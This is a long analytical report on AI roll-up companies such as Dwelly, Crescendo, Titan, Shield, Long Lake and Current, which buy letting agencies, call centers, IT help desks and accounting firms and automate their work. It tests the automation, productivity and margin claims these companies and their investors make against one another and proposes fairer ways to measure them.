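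The models are getting faster. In a September 2026 test by Basis, which sells accounting software, GPT-6 Astra completed a 50-tab tax workbook in half the time GPT-5.6 Sol needed, according to OpenAI's *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra*. The test covered only one workbook, and the result comes from Basis and its supplier, OpenAI. A faster draft also saves little time if an accountant still needs an hour to check it, so further savings will depend on whether drafts become reliable enough to need less checking.

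## How does the work change in a rental agency?

A rental agency spends much of its day passing messages between landlords, tenants and tradespeople, whereas a tax preparer mostly reads documents. A UK letting agent advertises a landlord's property, shows people around, checks applicants, draws up the contract, collects the rent and arranges repairs. Some landlords buy only some of these services. Somerset Council's *About KeyRing lettings* distinguishes full management from an "introduction only" service, in which the agent finds a tenant and the landlord does the rest.

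Agents take a share of the rent, which at Dwelly is about 10%, according to Online Marketplaces' *Ten Questions with Dan Lifshits, Co-Founder & COO of Dwelly* (2025). In the summer of 2026, Dwelly managed more than 15,000 properties with a combined rent of roughly £350 million a year. That is about £23,300 per property, so the fee would be around £2,330 a year. A landlord pays the same fee whether the boiler breaks down once or five times, so the agency gains if each breakdown takes less staff time.

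Dwelly's three founders spent 18 months running an agency in Hull before they wrote any software, according to *Backing Dwelly* by Nygaard, Goehre and Kitsberg, who all work for EQT Growth. EQT Growth led Dwelly's $170 million funding round in July 2026 with General Catalyst. Coulter (2026) reported in *AI rollup startup Dwelly raises $170m backed by EQT and General Catalyst* that the round consisted of $95 million in equity and a $75 million debt facility. Dwelly had also raised $93 million in February, more than half of it debt, so nearly half of its $263 million total is debt.

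The company has grown quickly, but more slowly than it planned. In February, its chief executive, Ilya Drozdov, was aiming for 50,000 properties by the end of the year, according to Kahn (2026) in *A startup buying up U.K. real estate brokers and streamlining their processes*. By late November it had 20 agencies and more than 17,000 properties.

### Which tasks the AI does

Dwelly co-founder Dan Lifshits told Kahn that in a typical branch of 10 to 15 people, only one is usually out showing homes. The rest handle emails, calls and coordination, which Dwelly wants to automate. The table combines managers' descriptions, including The Intermediary's *The Interview… Sam Humphreys, head of M&A at Dwelly* (2026), with the duties in two Dwelly job adverts, *Lettings Negotiator* (2026) and *Property Manager*.

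| Task | AI | Person at a desk | Person on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising and viewings | Answers questions, books viewings | Agrees the rent with the landlord | Shows the home |
| Choosing a tenant | Scores applications, flags doubts about affordability | Picks most of the applications the landlord sees | None |
| Contract and move-in | Requests the holding deposit and chases it | Completes reference checks, prepares the contract | Records the home's condition |
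| Rent | Follows up on payments, suggests new rents | Handles payment problems | None |
| Repairs | Sorts requests, books contractors and chases them | Settles disputes and unusual cases | Does the repair |
| Inspections and move-out | Helps prepare the work | Negotiates deductions from the deposit | Inspects the home |

Dwelly has published the most detail about finding tenants. *‘Autonomy is earned’* (Constantin, 2026) describes one sequence that the AI runs from start to finish. It decides when the applications are strong enough to send to the landlord, reads the landlord's reply and tells each applicant the result. It then asks the chosen applicant for a holding deposit and sends a reminder if no money arrives within 12 hours. The old software moved on to someone else after 48 hours without payment. The AI considers whether the applicant may still be interested but unable to pay yet because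 of travel, for example, and a person has to confirm any decision to move on. Staff still choose which applications go to the landlord about 80% of the time.

Lifshits told Constantin that the AI completed about 55% of the steps in a letting without human involvement, and that before April 2026 every step had needed a person. The second claim seems to conflict with General Catalyst's statement in August 2025 that Dwelly's AI could "fully coordinate open houses." Perhaps staff were still approving each booking.

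The 55% of steps said to involve no human may also include steps that a person approves. Each letting used to need at least 28 manual actions between agreeing the rent and the tenant moving in. The system now sends about 25 items per letting to a person. Almost half need only a one-click approval, which leaves about 13 that take more work. Thirteen is 54% less than 28, which is close to the 55% figure. If the approvals explain the match, staff still see nearly as many items as before but spend much less time on many of them. Dwelly wants to reduce the 13 to five.

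The company says it also finds tenants faster than traditional agencies do, though the times it reports have lengthened as it has grown. In January 2025, when it had about 1,500 properties, it reported an average of less than a week, compared with two to three weeks at a traditional agency. A year later, with more than 10,000 properties, it reported an average of just under two weeks. The first agencies may have been in places where homes were unusually easy to let, or the later ones may not have finished moving to the software.

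### From a broken boiler to a finished repair

If a tenant's boiler fails late on a Friday, someone at an ordinary agency passes the tenant's message to a local repair firm and may hear nothing more. The tenant has to chase the firm if it is slow to call, Drozdov explained in The Negotiator's *Why this tech boss wants to buy your lettings agency*.

At Dwelly, a chatbot replies to repair requests at any hour and asks for the details a contractor will need. The AI then records the problem, decides how urgent it is and sends it to a contractor or a member of staff. It can also choose the contractor, request parts, arrange the visit and keep the landlord and tenant informed, according to UKTN's *Dwelly raises £128m to scale AI operating system for UK lettings* (2026). If the contractor doesn't respond, the system sends reminders. A heating engineer still has to fix a broken boiler, and a property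 manager steps in if the landlord disputes the bill.

Dwelly relies on outside contractors for the repair itself. When it advertised for a Senior Operations Manager (Maintenance), each agency still had its own contractors, mostly inherited, with their own policies and procedures. By July 2026, Dwelly had built a platform and mobile app for contractors, according to its *Operations Associate* (2026) advert. The maintenance manager was also expected to increase income from contractor commissions. This gives Dwelly a reason to favor contractors who pay it, so landlords should ask how the AI chooses between them.

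Dwelly's figures for repair times don't agree. General Catalyst reported in August 2025 that the company had cut repair waits by 40%. *Dwelly secures £69 million to fuel rental marketplace expansion* (Doherty, 2026), published on 25 February 2026, gives a cut of 33%, from an industry average of 50 days to about 33. On the same day, Kahn reported a fall from 50 days to 20, a cut of 60%. The 20 days may apply only to agencies that fully use the software. Adding newly bought agencies to the average could explain why the reported reduction shrank from 40% to 33%.

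All these comparisons appear to use the national average as their baseline. An agency that already finished repairs in 35 days would show a 30% improvement on the day Dwelly bought it. A fairer comparison would be with the same agency's repair times before the purchase. It would also help to separate emergencies from small jobs, because an average that includes loose fence panels reveals little about how long tenants wait for heating repairs.

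### What 300 properties per manager means

PYMNTS reported Dwelly's claim that one property manager can oversee more than 300 properties, up from about 100 before the AI. At 300 each, 15,000 properties would need 50 managers instead of 150. With a fee of £2,330 per property, each manager would bring in about £700,000 a year instead of £233,000.

The phrase "can oversee" could describe the best managers or the average one. The Next Web's *Dwelly raises $170M to turn UK lettings agencies into software* interpreted it as the average, reporting that Dwelly's agents each handle more than 300. It also noted that the figures come from Dwelly, not an independent audit.

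Dwelly's hiring gives the claim some support. Its *Run Operations Manager* advert was for a job running a property management team of "50+ people," about enough to manage 15,000 properties at 300 per person. But this team covered only the agencies Dwelly had already integrated, so it may have managed far fewer properties. Dwelly also doesn't seem to treat 300 as a fixed standard. In September, its *Team Coordinator* (2026) advert let coordinators, who each lead up to ten managers, decide "what a sustainable portfolio size looks like."

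The number of properties per manager doesn't account for other staff. At Dwelly, managers handle repairs, safety compliance, inspections and move-outs, while separate teams find tenants and handle payments. If the old managers with 100 properties each did all of these jobs, part of the increase comes from dividing up the work differently. For example, a hypothetical agency with 300 properties might have three managers who do everything. After a reorganization, one manager could handle repairs and inspections, one negotiator could find tenants, and a payments clerk could spend half the week on rent. The number of properties per manager would triple, but staffing would fall only from three people to two and a half.

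The ratio is much smaller when all of Dwelly's staff are counted. In February 2026 Dwelly had close to 300 employees and just over 10,000 properties, or about 35 properties per employee. About 40 of those employees worked at headquarters on engineering, product and analytics, and some of the others may have sold homes instead of letting them. Drozdov told Kahn that Dwelly could have more than 1,500 employees by the time it reached 50,000 properties, which is at most 33 properties per employee. So in February the company's growth plan didn't assume that it would need fewer people per property. Each purchase adds an agency's full staff before it brings any savings.

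The ratio also depends on the properties. Agents don't handle repairs for introduction-only homes, so including them would make managers look more productive. Dwelly's purchase of Paramount Properties in London added about 1,100 fully managed homes, according to Wright (2026) in *Dwelly hits ten acquisitions in 2026 with latest London deal*, but the company hasn't said what share of its whole portfolio is fully managed. Even among fully managed homes, 300 new flats in a few buildings are much less work than 300 old houses spread across a county.

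### Why Long Lake reported a much smaller gain

Long Lake, the General Catalyst company that bought Amex GBT, also manages US homeowner associations. Homeowners in a development belong to the association and pay it to maintain shared areas such as roads and pools. The manager collects these payments, hires contractors and works for a board that the homeowners elect.

General Catalyst reported in August 2025 that AI tools had raised the productivity of Long Lake's association staff by 25% to 30%. Going from 100 properties per manager to 300 is a gain of 200%. If Dwelly's managers had improved only as much as Long Lake's staff, they would handle 125 to 130 properties each, and 15,000 properties would need 115 to 120 managers instead of 50.

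The Long Lake and Dwelly figures probably measure different things. Long Lake's covers "team members," which may include everyone who works on associations, while Dwelly's covers one job whose duties may have changed. General Catalyst didn't explain how Long Lake measured productivity. Long Lake's figure is also about a year older, and Dwelly only began introducing its current AI agents in April 2026.

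Letting agencies and association managers also do different work. A letting agency receives many similar requests, and one tenant can often approve a repair appointment alone. An association manager has to prepare budgets, attend meetings and deal with neighbors who disagree about how to spend shared money. AI can draft the budgets but can't easily resolve these disagreements.

Dwelly's own count of manual work suggests a gain between the two. If every manual touch took the same time, cutting the number per letting from 28 to 13 would let a negotiator handle about 2.2 times as many lettings. The true gain is probably smaller, because the AI has presumably taken over the easier tasks first. The count covers finding tenants, not managing properties, but it suggests that a tripling of output is near the most the software could have achieved by itself.

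### What outsiders say about the service

Little independent evidence exists on how tenants and landlords rate Dwelly's service. Dwelly's adverts list satisfaction scores among the measures managers must track, but it didn't include the scores in its 2026 funding announcements. Public reviews are also hard to combine because Dwelly keeps each agency's local name. An unhappy tenant would probably complain about the local agency and might never have heard of Dwelly.

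Property118's *What does AI really mean for the letting industry?* (2026), an interview with a Dwelly manager on a website for landlords, drew one relevant complaint. A reader had phoned a letting agent and reached an AI bot that didn't recognize the name of the person they wanted to speak to. The agent later said the bot's message was a garbled mess. The reader didn't name the agency, so the complaint may have nothing to do with Dwelly, but it shows how a phone bot can lose a message while the agency believes it answers every call.

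Other letting agents are much more cautious than Dwelly about letting AI work alone. *Letting agents identify tasks requiring human expertise over AI* (Loc, 2026) reports a survey by Propoly, a lettings software company, in which only 19% of agents would let AI draft a routine email without review and 12% would rely on it to flag possible problems in tenants' applications. They saw more use for it in compliance paperwork and reading documents. They wanted people to handle disputes, sensitive tenant circumstances and the final choice of tenant, which is fairly close to how Dwelly says it divides the work. The agents were judging a technology that could reduce the need for letting agents, and many may have used only basic tools.

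The survey also suggests that staff may not spend the time they save on sales. Nygaard and colleagues expect people freed from paperwork to win new customers and sell more services to existing ones. But asked how they would use five extra hours a week, 21% of agents chose a better work-life balance and only 12% chose winning new business. Dwelly can set sales targets, but it can't count on staff to use the time for sales unprompted.

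The share of landlords who stay after a purchase would be a useful outside check. EQT puts the industry's usual rate at about 90% to 95% a year, so a clear drop at Dwelly's agencies would be a bad sign. A high rate would be weaker evidence of how the agencies treat tenants, who can't switch to another letting agent without moving out.

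## How does the work change in a call center or an IT help desk?

Call centers and IT help desks take in requests, work out what each one is about, and either deal with it or pass it to someone who can. A letting agency does the same when a boiler fails, but software could finish more of the work in a call center or help desk, because a program with access to the right records can change a delivery address or unlock an email account by itself. It is also harder to check whether the software has dealt with a request, because a customer who gets no help may hang up.

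### Why Crescendo bought PartnerHero

Crescendo had 20 employees when it bought PartnerHero in October 2024. The purchase added 3,000 customer service staff and more than 200 business customers, including Airtable and Khan Academy, according to Crescendo (2024), which didn't disclose the price. Crescendo had won 10 to 15 clients of its own before the purchase, General Catalyst's Bhargava said in *The Revolution in Services*, a summer 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

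Talieh and Price (2024), the chief executives of PartnerHero and Crescendo, argue in *PartnerHero + Crescendo = Augmented AI* that a business that puts a chatbot in front of a separate call center ends up with two operations competing for the same contacts, and its customers get disjointed service. They say they combined their companies because one company that runs both can decide which contacts suit the AI and which need a person.

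Ten months after Crescendo bought PartnerHero, General Catalyst reported that Crescendo was still rolling out the AI to PartnerHero's clients. Crescendo now offers these clients a service in which AI drafts emails for a person to review and answers simple phone calls, while people take sensitive or complicated calls. PolyAI's objection to buying call centers applies here, because each client has to approve the AI that will talk to its customers.

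### A customer's call, step by step

Suppose a customer phones an online grocer because an item is missing from an order. AWS's *Crescendo.ai*, a product listing on Amazon's marketplace for business software, sets out what happens next:

1. The AI answers and loads the customer's past orders and earlier complaints from the grocer's records.
2. It compares the request with the grocer's policies and with similar past conversations, then replies.
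3. If it can't solve the problem, it passes the call to a Crescendo employee, along with what it has learned so far.
4. Software analyzes the finished conversation.
5. The system logs the result in the grocer's records.

The AI can also issue the refund if the grocer has connected its order system (Wilkinson, 2026, *Can Crescendo’s AI Agents Really Run the Whole CX Operation?*). Otherwise, it can only explain how refunds work.

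The listing advertises "zero wait time" when the employee takes over, but Crescendo's clients report short waits. In Crescendo's *Customer stories*, the software company RealVNC reports a 21-second wait for a person on chat, down from more than 100 seconds. Customers of the fashion brand Cuyana wait an average of 54 seconds, where they used to wait up to two days.

Crescendo's software scores every conversation for accuracy, empathy, compliance with the client's rules and whether it completed the task. Call centers have traditionally checked only a small sample of conversations. A human team also reviews conversations, including those the AI handled, according to Crescendo's *Human-Backed Outsourcing Services*.

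Crescendo uses failed conversations to improve its system. *Crescendo Launches a “Self-Improving” CX Platform* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one AI agent that looks for the cause of a failure, another that drafts a fix and a third that tests it on simulated contacts. A manager then approves or rejects the change. Current's engineers improve Tax AI in a similar way, but they can learn from returns that accountants have corrected. Nobody writes a corrected version of a phone call, so Crescendo has to judge the call by how it went.

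### How the client pays

Crescendo's *Pricing* lists $2.99 per resolution, with plans that include 4,000 resolutions a month for just under $12,000. At that price, clients share a team of human agents with other clients, and a dedicated team costs extra. Sacra's *Crescendo Moves to Per Solve Guarantees* reports lower starting prices of $1.25 when AI does the work and $2.25 when people are included. The prices may have changed or may be for different plans.

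Under the $2.99 plan, the client pays the same whether AI or a person solves the problem. As an invented example, suppose a contact costs Crescendo 50 cents if the AI handles it and $5 if a person does. If the AI handles 70% of contacts, the average cost is $1.85 and Crescendo keeps $1.14 of each fee. If the AI handles 45%, Crescendo roughly breaks even. Hourly billing rewards long calls, but this plan gives Crescendo a reason to keep callers away from its staff.

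Crescendo (2025) offers new clients a guarantee that limits this risk. Software predicts how satisfied each customer was, and Crescendo refunds the client for every contact that scores 2 or lower. New clients also don't pay for the AI until its predicted satisfaction beats that of their previous provider's AI. The comparison covers only contacts that an AI resolved, so it leaves out customers who needed a person's help. Crescendo can also adjust the number of dissatisfied contacts before it pays the refunds.

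Wilkinson reported Crescendo's claim that dissatisfaction fell from 5.8% to 0.68% in under a year. For a client with 4,000 contacts a month at $2.99 each, that would cut the monthly refund from about $694 to $81. Better service may explain the fall, but Crescendo's own software produces the score, and Crescendo refunds less when the score is good. A client would be wise to have its own staff listen to a random sample of calls.

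### What the AI can do and what it does

General Catalyst claimed in August 2025 that Crescendo's platform "can fully automate 80%+ of customer interactions." This describes what the system can do, presumably for a client whose customers ask suitable questions, rather than the share it has automated across all of Crescendo's clients. Other figures from Crescendo and its investor are mostly lower.

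| Claim | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| General Catalyst, August 2025 | Over 80% | Interactions the platform can fully automate |
| Bhargava, summer 2025 | 50–70% | Call center workflows that AI can automate |
| Crescendo, August 2026 | About 70% | Customer issues resolved "from day one", across deployments |
| Rio | 90% | Questions from shoppers before they buy |
| EVPassport, a car-charging network | 70% | Inquiries handled by AI |
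| RealVNC | 60% | Issues resolved by AI |
| Kiki Milk | Over 50% | Email inquiries handled by AI |

The 70% that Crescendo reported in August 2026 is the closest to an overall figure. However, "deployments" probably means only clients that use the AI, not those that still rely mainly on PartnerHero's staff. If the clients using the AI accounted for half of all contacts, it would be resolving 35% of the total. It is also unclear from the wording whether a person helped with some of the 70%.

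The AI's share of the work seems to be growing. Crescendo told Wilkinson's publication, CX Today, that its AI handled 600% more volume than a year earlier, for 200% more clients. That is seven times the volume for three times as many clients, or about 2.3 times as much per client. Either the AI now does more for each client, or the newer clients are much larger.

General Catalyst's most striking example is a regional telecom company where Crescendo tripled the number of resolved calls in the first week. General Catalyst says customers had stopped reporting problems because they kept getting busy signals or long waits. This could well be true. Suppose 1,000 customers call in a week, 800 can't get through, and staff solve the problems of the other 200. If an AI answers all 1,000 calls and solves 600, resolved calls have tripled, even though 400 customers still have a problem.

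General Catalyst didn't name the company, give the number of calls or explain how it decided that a call was resolved. A single week's calls could also include a backlog from people who had been trying to get through. Still, the example shows why automation may save less on staff than its share of calls suggests. When it's easier to get through, more people call, and some of them will need to talk to a person.

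### What counts as resolved

Many companies judge a bot by its containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a person. The rate is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure whether people got help.

Suppose 1,000 people call and the AI passes 200 to staff. The other 800 calls end with the AI, so the containment rate is 80%. Of those 800 callers, 600 got what they needed, so the AI solved 60% of all the problems. Another 120 gave up, and 80 will call again tomorrow. In the company's records, the 120 who gave up look the same as satisfied customers, because they didn't ask for a person and never called back. The 80 who call again may count as two successes each if the second call goes well, and a client that pays per resolution could pay for both.

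Matt Price, who ran Crescendo until July 2026, has made much the same criticism. *Outcome-Based Pricing in CX* (Roche, 2026) reports his view that containment rates can ignore problems that remain unsolved later. Call Centre Helper's *Crescendo Launches New Total Outcome Guarantee* reports his view that charging for each problem a bot supposedly solves can lead to poor results for customers. Price was selling an alternative, but the criticism is sound.

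Crescendo's alternative, predicted satisfaction, should flag a caller who swears at the bot but is less likely to flag one whom the bot has politely misled. If the AI promises a refund within five days and the customer thanks it, the transcript is the same whether or not the refund arrives.

A satisfaction score can also leave out unhappy customers. Pied Parker, another Crescendo client, reports 99.98% satisfaction "excluding process issues". The exclusion may be fair to the agents, who can't change a client's bad refund policy, but customers affected by that policy are still unhappy.

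Even the number of contacts is ambiguous. Crescendo advertises a 65% fall in tickets at SimpleSUB Water as a success, while General Catalyst presents a rise in resolved calls at the telecom company as a success. Fewer tickets could mean that customers have fewer problems, or that they have given up asking. Better evidence would come from counting how many customers return with the same problem within a week or two, surveying a random sample of customers, and checking the client's records to see whether promised refunds went out.

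### A help desk ticket at Titan

IT support has an advantage here because software can check the results of many fixes. For example, it can test whether an employee who needed access to a folder can now open it.

In August 2025, Titan, the IT support company backed by General Catalyst, announced its purchase of RFA. RFA looks after the computer systems of more than 400 customers, including hedge funds and private equity firms. It handles around 100,000 tickets (requests for help) a year, according to CRN's *Titan Scores $74M Funding To Build AI Platform And Acquire MSPs*. That is about five a week per customer.

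If a new analyst at a hedge fund needed to open a folder of client files, a technician would read the fund's special instructions, find out who can approve the request, write to that person, wait for an answer and then change the permission. David Heffernan, Titan's chief technology officer, told CRN that AI agents are good at this kind of task. They can read the instructions, request approval, and pass the ticket to someone more senior if necessary. They can also detect when tickets from several customers share a cause, such as a fault in an email service, so that technicians can fix it for everyone.

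IT firms use different systems, but Heffernan said their customers ask for much the same things. If so, Titan could reuse most of its software at the next firm it buys. But an AI's mistakes could do more harm at an IT help desk, where it might give the wrong person access to a hedge fund's files, than in a call center, where it might misquote a delivery date.

General Catalyst claimed that Titan's tools cut the time for tasks such as setting up a new user from weeks to minutes. Most of those weeks were probably spent waiting for approvals or for a technician to pick up the ticket. The new employee benefits greatly from the shorter wait, but the IT firm saves only the time its technicians spent doing the work.

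### Where Titan's 38% comes from

The figure for how much of Titan's work AI can do comes from Bhargava's July 2025 podcast interview, in which he said that one of General Catalyst's investments in IT support was seeing "38% automation". He didn't name the company in that sentence, but Titan is the obvious candidate. Titan announced that it had bought RFA a month after the interview, so the 38% probably comes from trials at other IT firms. General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Titan* (2025) confirms that Titan ran early pilots with such firms.

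Bhargava also didn't say what the 38% was a share of. Elsewhere in the interview, he explained that General Catalyst's teams follow workers around, list their tasks, add up the hours and estimate how many of those hours AI could take over. A 38% share of hours would be impressive, but a 38% share of tickets would be much less so, because the easiest tickets are usually the quickest. Suppose AI took over 38,000 of RFA's 100,000 tickets, and those had taken technicians 10 minutes each while the rest took 40. AI would then save only about 13% of the technicians' time.

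Private Equity Wire reported a lower estimate, also from General Catalyst, that up to 30% of Titan's client workload could be automated. Neither figure is precise enough to work out how many more customers a technician at RFA can now look after.

### Shield's 36-fold speed-up

Shield, the IT platform owned by Thrive Holdings, uses two programs it launched with Thrive and OpenAI in 2025. Sentinel reads incoming tickets, rates their urgency and sends each to a suitable engineer. Spectre assists the engineer and directs AI agents that can handle some requests, according to Channel Insider's *Shield Technology Partners Announces $100M Investment*.

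By February 2026, the programs were working on software and email problems, which make up more than 60% of Shield's tickets. For several tasks, they had cut the median time to a solution by more than half, according to Shield Technology Partners' *Shield Raises $100 Million from Thrive Holdings* (2026). These figures don't mean that AI solved 60% of the tickets or that every ticket was solved faster. The median can also fall while the slowest tickets, which are often the ones customers remember, take as long as before.

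Six months later, Shield claimed to have made help desk resolution 36 times faster. The Next Web pointed out that the company hadn't published the original resolution time. The claim could mean cutting a ticket from three days to two hours, which saves an employee almost three days of waiting, or from 36 minutes to one, which saves 35 minutes. Resolution time also doesn't measure how much work the engineer was spared, because a ticket can wait in a queue for days and then need only five minutes' attention.

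The claim also depends on which tickets Shield counted. Suppose a help desk has 100 tickets that take an hour each, and ten of them are password resets. If AI makes the resets 36 times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to just over 90, a saving of less than 10%. The jump from twice as fast in February to 36 times in August may reflect better software, but it could also come from quoting the best task instead of several. Shield could settle this by publishing times for the same kinds of ticket before and after, along with the share that customers had to reopen.

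### Evidence from outside the roll-ups

The best-known study of AI in customer support, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), covers a tool much older than today's. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used data on 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, mostly in 2020 and 2021. During chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use or ignore. Because some agents got it earlier, the economists could compare agents with and without it. The tool raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

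The study is good evidence that AI can help support staff, especially new ones. It can't show how many calls a current model could handle alone, because a person wrote or approved every reply.

The models have since improved quickly on tests of full automation. In June 2025, Barres and colleagues at Sierra, a company that sells customer service AI, published *τ²-Bench*. One part simulates a phone company's help line, where the AI has to guide a customer through fixing a phone. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these cases. Two months later, OpenAI reported 96.7% for GPT-5. The test measures success by whether the phone works at the end, rather than by whether the conversation ended politely. Unlike a real help line, though, the simulation has no customers who hang up in frustration and no errors in the company's records.

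Real companies have had more trouble. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats after one month. Klarna also reported 25% fewer repeat inquiries, which suggests that customers hadn't merely given up. But in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting human agents again.

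In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to keep up. In August, the bank reversed the cuts, apologized and admitted that it still needed the 45 people.

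## Are the bought firms more profitable, and did earlier roll-ups pay?

Several AI roll-ups report that the firms they bought now earn more or grow faster, but nearly all the figures come from the companies or their investors. Numica told Gioino that its first practice had raised its margin from 37% to 52% in two months, and it expects to reach 70%. Long Lake's chief executive, Alex Taubman, claimed that the homeowner association management firms it bought used to grow by 0% to 5% a year and now grow by more than 20%, according to Business Travel News Europe's *Long Lake's transformation plan for Amex GBT will take years*. The table lists these and the other claims about profit or revenue.

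| Company | Reported result | Source and date | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numica | Margin at its first practice up from 37% to 52% in two months, 70% projected | Gioino, November 2026 | Type of margin, time of year, results at the other six practices |
| Crescendo | Gross margins going to 60–65% or more as PartnerHero's clients get the AI | General Catalyst, August 2025 | Starting margin, number of clients already at that level |
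| Dwelly | EBITDA margins doubled at agencies fully on its system | General Catalyst, August 2025 | Both margins, number of agencies |
| Long Lake | Growth in association management up from 0–5% to over 20% a year | Business Travel News Europe, 2026 | Effect of purchases on growth, profit |
| "Some" General Catalyst companies | EBITDA of $100 million in under two years | Sourcery, undated | Names, how much of the EBITDA they bought |
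| Gruve, an IT consultancy | A $5 million security firm grown to $15 million in revenue in six months, with an 80% gross margin | *The AI services transformation may be harder than VCs think*, September 2025 | Whether $5 million was the firm's revenue or its price, EBITDA |
| Current | Revenue up from over $300 million to over $500 million in a year | Reuters, June 2025; Current, June 2026 | Organic growth, any measure of profit |

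### Why the margins can't be compared

Numica's starting margin of 37% is far above the 10% to 15% EBITDA margin typical of the accounting firms these buyers look for. Numica may be quoting a gross margin, or a profit before subtracting the owner's pay. If revenue stayed the same, the practice cut its costs by 24%, from $63 to $48 per $100 of revenue.

Software probably didn't cause all of that change in two months. Some costs, such as billing and hiring, may have moved from the practice to Numica's head office. A cut in the owner's pay could also have raised the margin. If a practice with revenue of $1 million paid its owner $150,000 a year and now pays $50,000 for part-time work, its margin rises by 10 percentage points without any AI. The season also complicates the comparison, because a tax practice can look far more profitable in March than in January.

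Crescendo's 60–65% is a gross margin, so it leaves out the cost of engineers, sales staff and offices. Navin Chaddha of the venture firm Mayfield, which backs Gruve, expects companies of this kind to have gross margins of 60% to 70% and net income of 20% to 30% of revenue. That is an investor's forecast, but it gives an idea of how much these other costs reduce profit.

Crescendo's target also requires a lot of automation. In the previous section's invented pricing example, the gross margin would reach 60% only once AI handled about 85% of contacts. Crescendo reported that AI was handling about 70% of contacts in August 2026. Its real costs may be lower than those in the example, and some clients pay on other plans.

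General Catalyst's claim about Dwelly covers only agencies where the technology was "fully deployed". Dwelly owned six agencies at the time, so the claim could be based on only one or two, and those may have been the easiest to convert. General Catalyst also didn't give the figures before and after the doubling, and going from 5% to 10% would be a much smaller achievement than going from 20% to 40%.

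EBITDA also leaves out interest, which matters at Dwelly. In February 2026, when it managed just over 10,000 properties, it arranged to borrow up to £37 million from the lender Trinity Capital, according to Fortune (2026). At the roughly £2,330 per property estimated earlier, its fees came to about £23 million a year. If Dwelly borrowed the full amount at 10%, interest would be £3.7 million a year, or 16% of those fees. At that level, a group whose EBITDA margin had doubled from 10% to 20% would spend most of its EBITDA on interest. Fees should also rise, though, because Dwelly borrowed to buy more agencies.

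General Catalyst told TechCrunch that the companies in its program were already profitable, unlike most startups. But these companies buy firms that already make money, so they will show a profit from the start unless they spend more on engineers, interest and head office than those firms earn.

### Did Long Lake reach $100 million in EBITDA?

The claim that Long Lake reached $100 million in EBITDA has no sound public source. In its introduction to an interview with General Catalyst's Marc Bhargava, Sourcery reported that "some" of the companies in his program had reached that level, but didn't name them. Capital and Clarity's *The General Catalyst Behind $1.5 Billion of AI Roll-Ups*, a newsletter from a company that sells finance services, attributed the figure to Long Lake without citing a source. Long Lake is the obvious candidate because it had bought more businesses than the others in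 the program, but it has not published accounts that would confirm the figure.

Even if the $100 million EBITDA figure is right, it doesn't show that AI made the businesses more profitable. Capital and Clarity also reported that Long Lake had raised $670 million. At 7 times EBITDA, a plausible price for small service firms, that would buy about $96 million of EBITDA. Long Lake could therefore have reached $100 million almost entirely by buying firms, without changing how they operated.

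The purchase of Amex GBT makes the total even less informative. Matt Zito, who brokers sales of travel companies, put the price at almost 12 times EBITDA, which implies that Amex GBT had EBITDA of at least $525 million. If Long Lake had $100 million of EBITDA before the purchase, its EBITDA rose more than sixfold when the deal closed.

### How much of Current's growth came from purchases?

Current's revenue rose by about two-thirds, or $200 million, between June 2025 and June 2026, but it is unclear how much of the increase came from firms it already owned. Its executives told Hu that it had a two-year budget of $500 million for buying firms. If Current spent half of that in the first year, at the usual price of about one year's revenue, it would have bought roughly $250 million of revenue, more than the whole increase.

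Current's published counts of firms allow another rough estimate. In June 2025 it had 20 firms with average revenue of $15 million. A year later it had almost 30. If the ten or so new firms also averaged $15 million, they added $150 million, and the original 20 grew by $50 million, or 17%. If the new firms averaged $20 million, the original 20 didn't grow. Steve Stagner, Current's chief executive, says the company is "focused on transformative topline growth", so its organic growth rate would best show whether the plan is working, but Current hasn't published it.

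Amex GBT's purchase of its competitor CWT shows how much one acquisition can distort a growth rate. Amex GBT's revenue rose 12% in 2025, when it owned CWT for only the last four months. In the first quarter of 2026, with CWT included throughout, revenue was up 35% on a year earlier, Business Travel News reported.

### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would include every firm a roll-up bought in a given period, even those slow to adopt the software. It would compare a full year before each purchase with later full years, using the same measure of profit. That measure should subtract the firm's share of head office costs, the fees for running AI models and a normal salary for whatever work the owner does. The cost of building the software should be subtracted from the group's profit.

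The test also needs firms that no AI roll-up bought, because fees and wages change across a whole industry. Firms owned by ordinary private equity funds would be a useful comparison. They also get shared departments and cheaper labor abroad, so any extra gain at the AI roll-up's firms would be easier to credit to AI. A comparison with independent firms that buy AI tax software from a company such as Basis would show whether firms gain more from AI when a roll-up owns them than when they buy it from a vendor.

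Current could run a better test as it extends Tax AI from the pilot firms to the rest of its almost 30 partner firms. If it chose at random which firms got the tool first, it could estimate the tool's effect by comparing them with the firms still waiting. Private equity funds have no reason to publish such a test, but Current might, because it recruits accountants by promising better software.

Amex GBT has the best public baseline because it published accounts until it left the stock exchange. It also reported keeping 96% of its clients since buying CWT. If Long Lake published the same figures in 2028, outsiders could see whether profit had improved and clients had stayed. They would need to look at profit both before and after interest, because Amex GBT may now carry more debt. Fitch and S&P both warned of this while the deal was pending, according to S&P Global's *Long Lake's €5.39B takeover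 of Amex GBT tops European M&A activity* (2026).

The results will take time. On a podcast hosted by Elad Gil, who has invested in Long Lake, Taubman said that the company's early purchases needed "over a year" before AI showed up in the business. He said the work now saves time almost at once because about 80% of the software is the same in every industry. Taubman also expects the full transformation of Amex GBT to take more than three years. Meanwhile, AI could reduce demand for the service itself. Cara Whitehill, a travel investor, told Business Travel News Europe that business travelers can increasingly find trips with AI without contacting an agency.

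### Does fixing AI's mistakes use up the savings?

In September 2025, Connie Loizos of TechCrunch pointed out in *The AI services transformation may be harder than VCs think* that a roll-up that cuts staff has fewer people to catch the AI's errors, but one that keeps them to correct those errors may never achieve the higher margins.

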